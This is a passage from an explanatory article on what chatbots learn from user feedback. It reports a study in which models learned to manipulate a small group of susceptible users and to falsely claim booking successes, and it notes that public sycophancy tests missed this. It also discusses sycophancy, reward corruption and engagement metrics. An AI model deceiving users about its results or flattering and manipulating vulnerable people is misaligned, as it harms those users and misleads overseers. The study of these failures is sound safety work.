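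Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding such a failure. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Graders could recognise open encouragement of harm in conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester would not have, but they often missed subtler manipulation.

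Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples from safety datasets, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up 75% of the training data. Its scores on the public tests improved, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using a grader to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then discouraged users from booking.

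The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do, but not how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers designed the users' reactions. The models were also small by current standards, though the largest, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family, also became more harmful. Sharma and colleagues later found above-average approval among real users for potentially harmful conversations with Claude. This supports the assumption that some people reward harmful responses, but it does not show that Claude had learned to target those people.

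Models can mislead paid annotators too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it cannot tailor its responses to that person. A chatbot with memory has far more information about its users. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Some people may also deliberately reward harmful answers to corrupt later versions of a model. Developers can limit any one account's influence and train with a separate safety reward, so that ratings alone do not determine what the model learns.

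### The dispute over engagement

Meta's developers defend engagement as a goal for chatbots that people use for entertainment and companionship. Nie and colleagues point out that millions of people use such products, but social conversation has no correct answers to test against, as mathematics does. Developers can, however, measure engagement in a controlled experiment. Nie and colleagues also argue that engagement need not conflict with other goals, since the chatbots became better at staying in character over the same period.

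That evidence shows that a more engaging chatbot can also follow instructions better, but not that people benefit from using it more. The report names well-being as one purpose of the product, yet it mainly measures use, instruction-following and faults in responses. An average also doesn't show which users caused an increase. Suppose active users send an average of 20 messages a week. If 1% of them start sending 220 and nobody else changes, engagement depth rises by 10%. The A/B test would show the same increase if everyone sent two more messages a week, but only the first case would suggest that some people might have become dependent.

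Georgetown Law (2025) argues that companies have an incentive to make chatbots agreeable because people enjoy agreement. It cites research in which well-written sycophantic answers were sometimes preferred to correct ones, and warns that sycophancy can do serious harm, especially to people with mental health problems. Frequent use could be part of the problem for these people, but it would count as success under Meta's engagement metrics.

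Longer-term measures would not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would reduce the reward for flattery that pleases users only in the moment, but Han and colleagues caution that distant outcomes, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a response. People who have become dependent on a chatbot may also be the most likely to return. Asking current and former users some weeks later whether the chatbot had been good for them would provide different information.

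Strong attachment also makes faults harder to correct. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observes that even users without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model, and argues that companies should give them at least several months to move to another one. This attachment may mean that the model has real value for its users, which a developer should not dismiss. But users who have grown used to flattery can rate a more honest replacement worse at first, and a company that relies on ratings alone would bring the flattery back.
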